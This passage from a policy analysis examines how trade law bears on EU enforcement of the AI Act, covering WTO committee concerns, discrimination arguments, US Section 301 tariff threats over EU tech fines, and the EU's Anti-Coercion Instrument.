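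Disagreements about AI rules go first to the TBT Committee, where members can raise a "specific trade concern". The country that made the rule has to answer questions in front of the other members, but nobody issues a ruling. Members raise more concerns about digital products there than in any other WTO body. The EU notified the committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, before lawmakers had added the duties for general-purpose models. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, sees the committee as a form of peer review that lets governments find and fix problems with AI rules early. The committee held a session in 2025 on critical technologies, including AI and semiconductors, according to a WTO notice carried by Business and Maritime West Africa.

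Discrimination would be the main issue in a trade challenge to the Act. The Act's thresholds don't mention nationality, but most of the companies above them are American, and neutral wording is not a complete defence. In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the United States lost because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The Appellate Body asked whether the difference in impact came only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The EU could answer that training compute is a rough measure of risk and that the same threshold applies to the French developer Mistral. The EU's first information requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia. That defence would be weaker if the Commission fined American companies but overlooked a comparable failure by a European one.

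The EU openly treats foreign providers differently by requiring them, but not European providers, to appoint a representative in the EU. This is probably lawful, because authorities can already reach companies based in the EU.

In December 2022, China challenged US chip controls at the WTO by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute. It argued, among other things, that the controls discriminated against it and broke the ban on export restrictions. The United States replied that the WTO could not review national security measures. China does not appear to have asked for a panel since, and it has little reason to, because the United States could appeal any ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

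The United States would have a fair defence on the merits. Article XXI covers trade in goods that serves, "directly or indirectly", to supply a military establishment, even when there is no emergency. The Commerce Department could show that the Chinese military uses such chips. It would have more trouble defending restrictions on chips for a Chinese shopping app. Making either argument would also concede that a panel may review it.

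### American pressure on European fines

The United States has mostly responded to EU technology rules by threatening tariffs instead of filing WTO complaints. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Under Section 301, the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates a foreign practice, takes comments and holds hearings. It may impose tariffs if it finds the practice "unreasonable" and a burden on US commerce, even if the practice breaks no trade agreement.

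In December 2025, after EU fines on X and Google, the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened "fees or restrictions" on European service companies and named nine of them, including Mistral (TechInformed). The USTR said it would treat other countries that copied the EU's approach the same way (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026, the US and EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, set out how a Section 301 case might work if those talks failed.

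In July the Commission fined Google again. The next day President Trump said he would "immediately" open a Section 301 investigation into EU fines on American companies, according to CBS News's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Three days later the USTR had not formally opened one, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), and no notice appears to have followed by early December. USTR's official list, *Section 301 Investigations*, had no case on EU technology rules in May. It did include a 2025 case against Brazil that covers digital trade, among other complaints, and has already led to measures.

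US pressure took other forms in the autumn. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Boston 25 News) reports that in September the US Justice Department asked to support X's challenge to a €120 million fine at the EU's General Court. In October the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to two unnamed sources in a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission declined to comment.

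On 25 November the USTR proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, including up to 15% on EU goods. Its stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity, not technology fines. The proposals replace emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February (Hunton, *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). The EU rate matches the ceiling in its 2025 deal with Trump. A Commission spokesman denied that Europe causes overcapacity and said he expected Washington to respect that ceiling (Frankl, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, 2026). But the USTR also proposed an alternative 20% rate in case it finds the EU's commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026).

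European companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. Raising US tariffs on those goods by five percentage points would add €25 billion a year in duties if nothing were exempt and trade did not shrink. American importers would pay this first. A commissioner deciding whether to fine Anthropic under the AI Act in 2027 would know that these duties could far exceed the fine, which is estimated to be at most about $1.5 billion.

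The tariff could also arrive before an AI Act fine, which is unlikely before 2028. The overcapacity investigation took eight and a half months from opening to findings. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would produce findings by the autumn. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with Washington. Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants* quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer calling recent measures under the Digital Markets Act "de facto forced technology transfer". US officials could make the same charge against an order to open a model's weights to EU experts, although the experts must keep what they see confidential.

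A tariff imposed over an AI fine would probably violate WTO rules. In 2020 a WTO panel found that US Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods discriminated against China and exceeded the rates the United States had promised. The United States appealed, and the appeal has not been decided.

### The EU's anti-coercion law

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), lets the EU respond as a last resort to economic coercion by another country. The European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* (2023) summarises the definition of coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to make the EU or a member state take a particular decision.

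Threatening new tariffs unless the Commission dropped a case against OpenAI would fit that definition closely. The October message about steel is harder to classify. Declining to lower an existing tariff looks like ordinary bargaining, but in this case the condition for lowering it was weaker enforcement of a law.

The Commission first examines the threat. The Council, where the member states vote, then decides whether it amounts to coercion, and talks with the other country follow. The EU can restrict trade in goods and services and access to public contracts, among other measures, only if those talks fail. Houthoff's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, a law firm's guide, warns that the measures could reach even multinational companies with no presence in the EU. In an AI dispute, the EU could restrict American cloud or model providers, but this would also hurt European businesses that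 depend on them.

The EU does not appear to have made a formal finding of coercion under this law. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026 by the trade policy research group GTPO, attributes this to the voting threshold. A finding needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. GTPO collected 27 episodes of pressure on member states since 2016, and the countries most exposed never numbered more than seven. A vote could still pass, since unaffected countries can support a finding out of solidarity, and a tariff on all EU goods would hit every member. But exposure to a tariff can also make a government more cautious, and one with large car exports may prefer milder enforcement by the AI Office to a trade war.

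GTPO proposes that the Commission make the finding and the member states keep control of the response. A finding would carry more weight if it came quickly, before the Commission had to decide on the fine that prompted the threat. The Commission also planned to present a fund or similar "solidarity mechanism" in December for countries under such pressure. That may help AI enforcement as much as any counter-tariff, because the steelmakers and car workers hurt by retaliation for a fine on an AI developer would have had no part in the violation.
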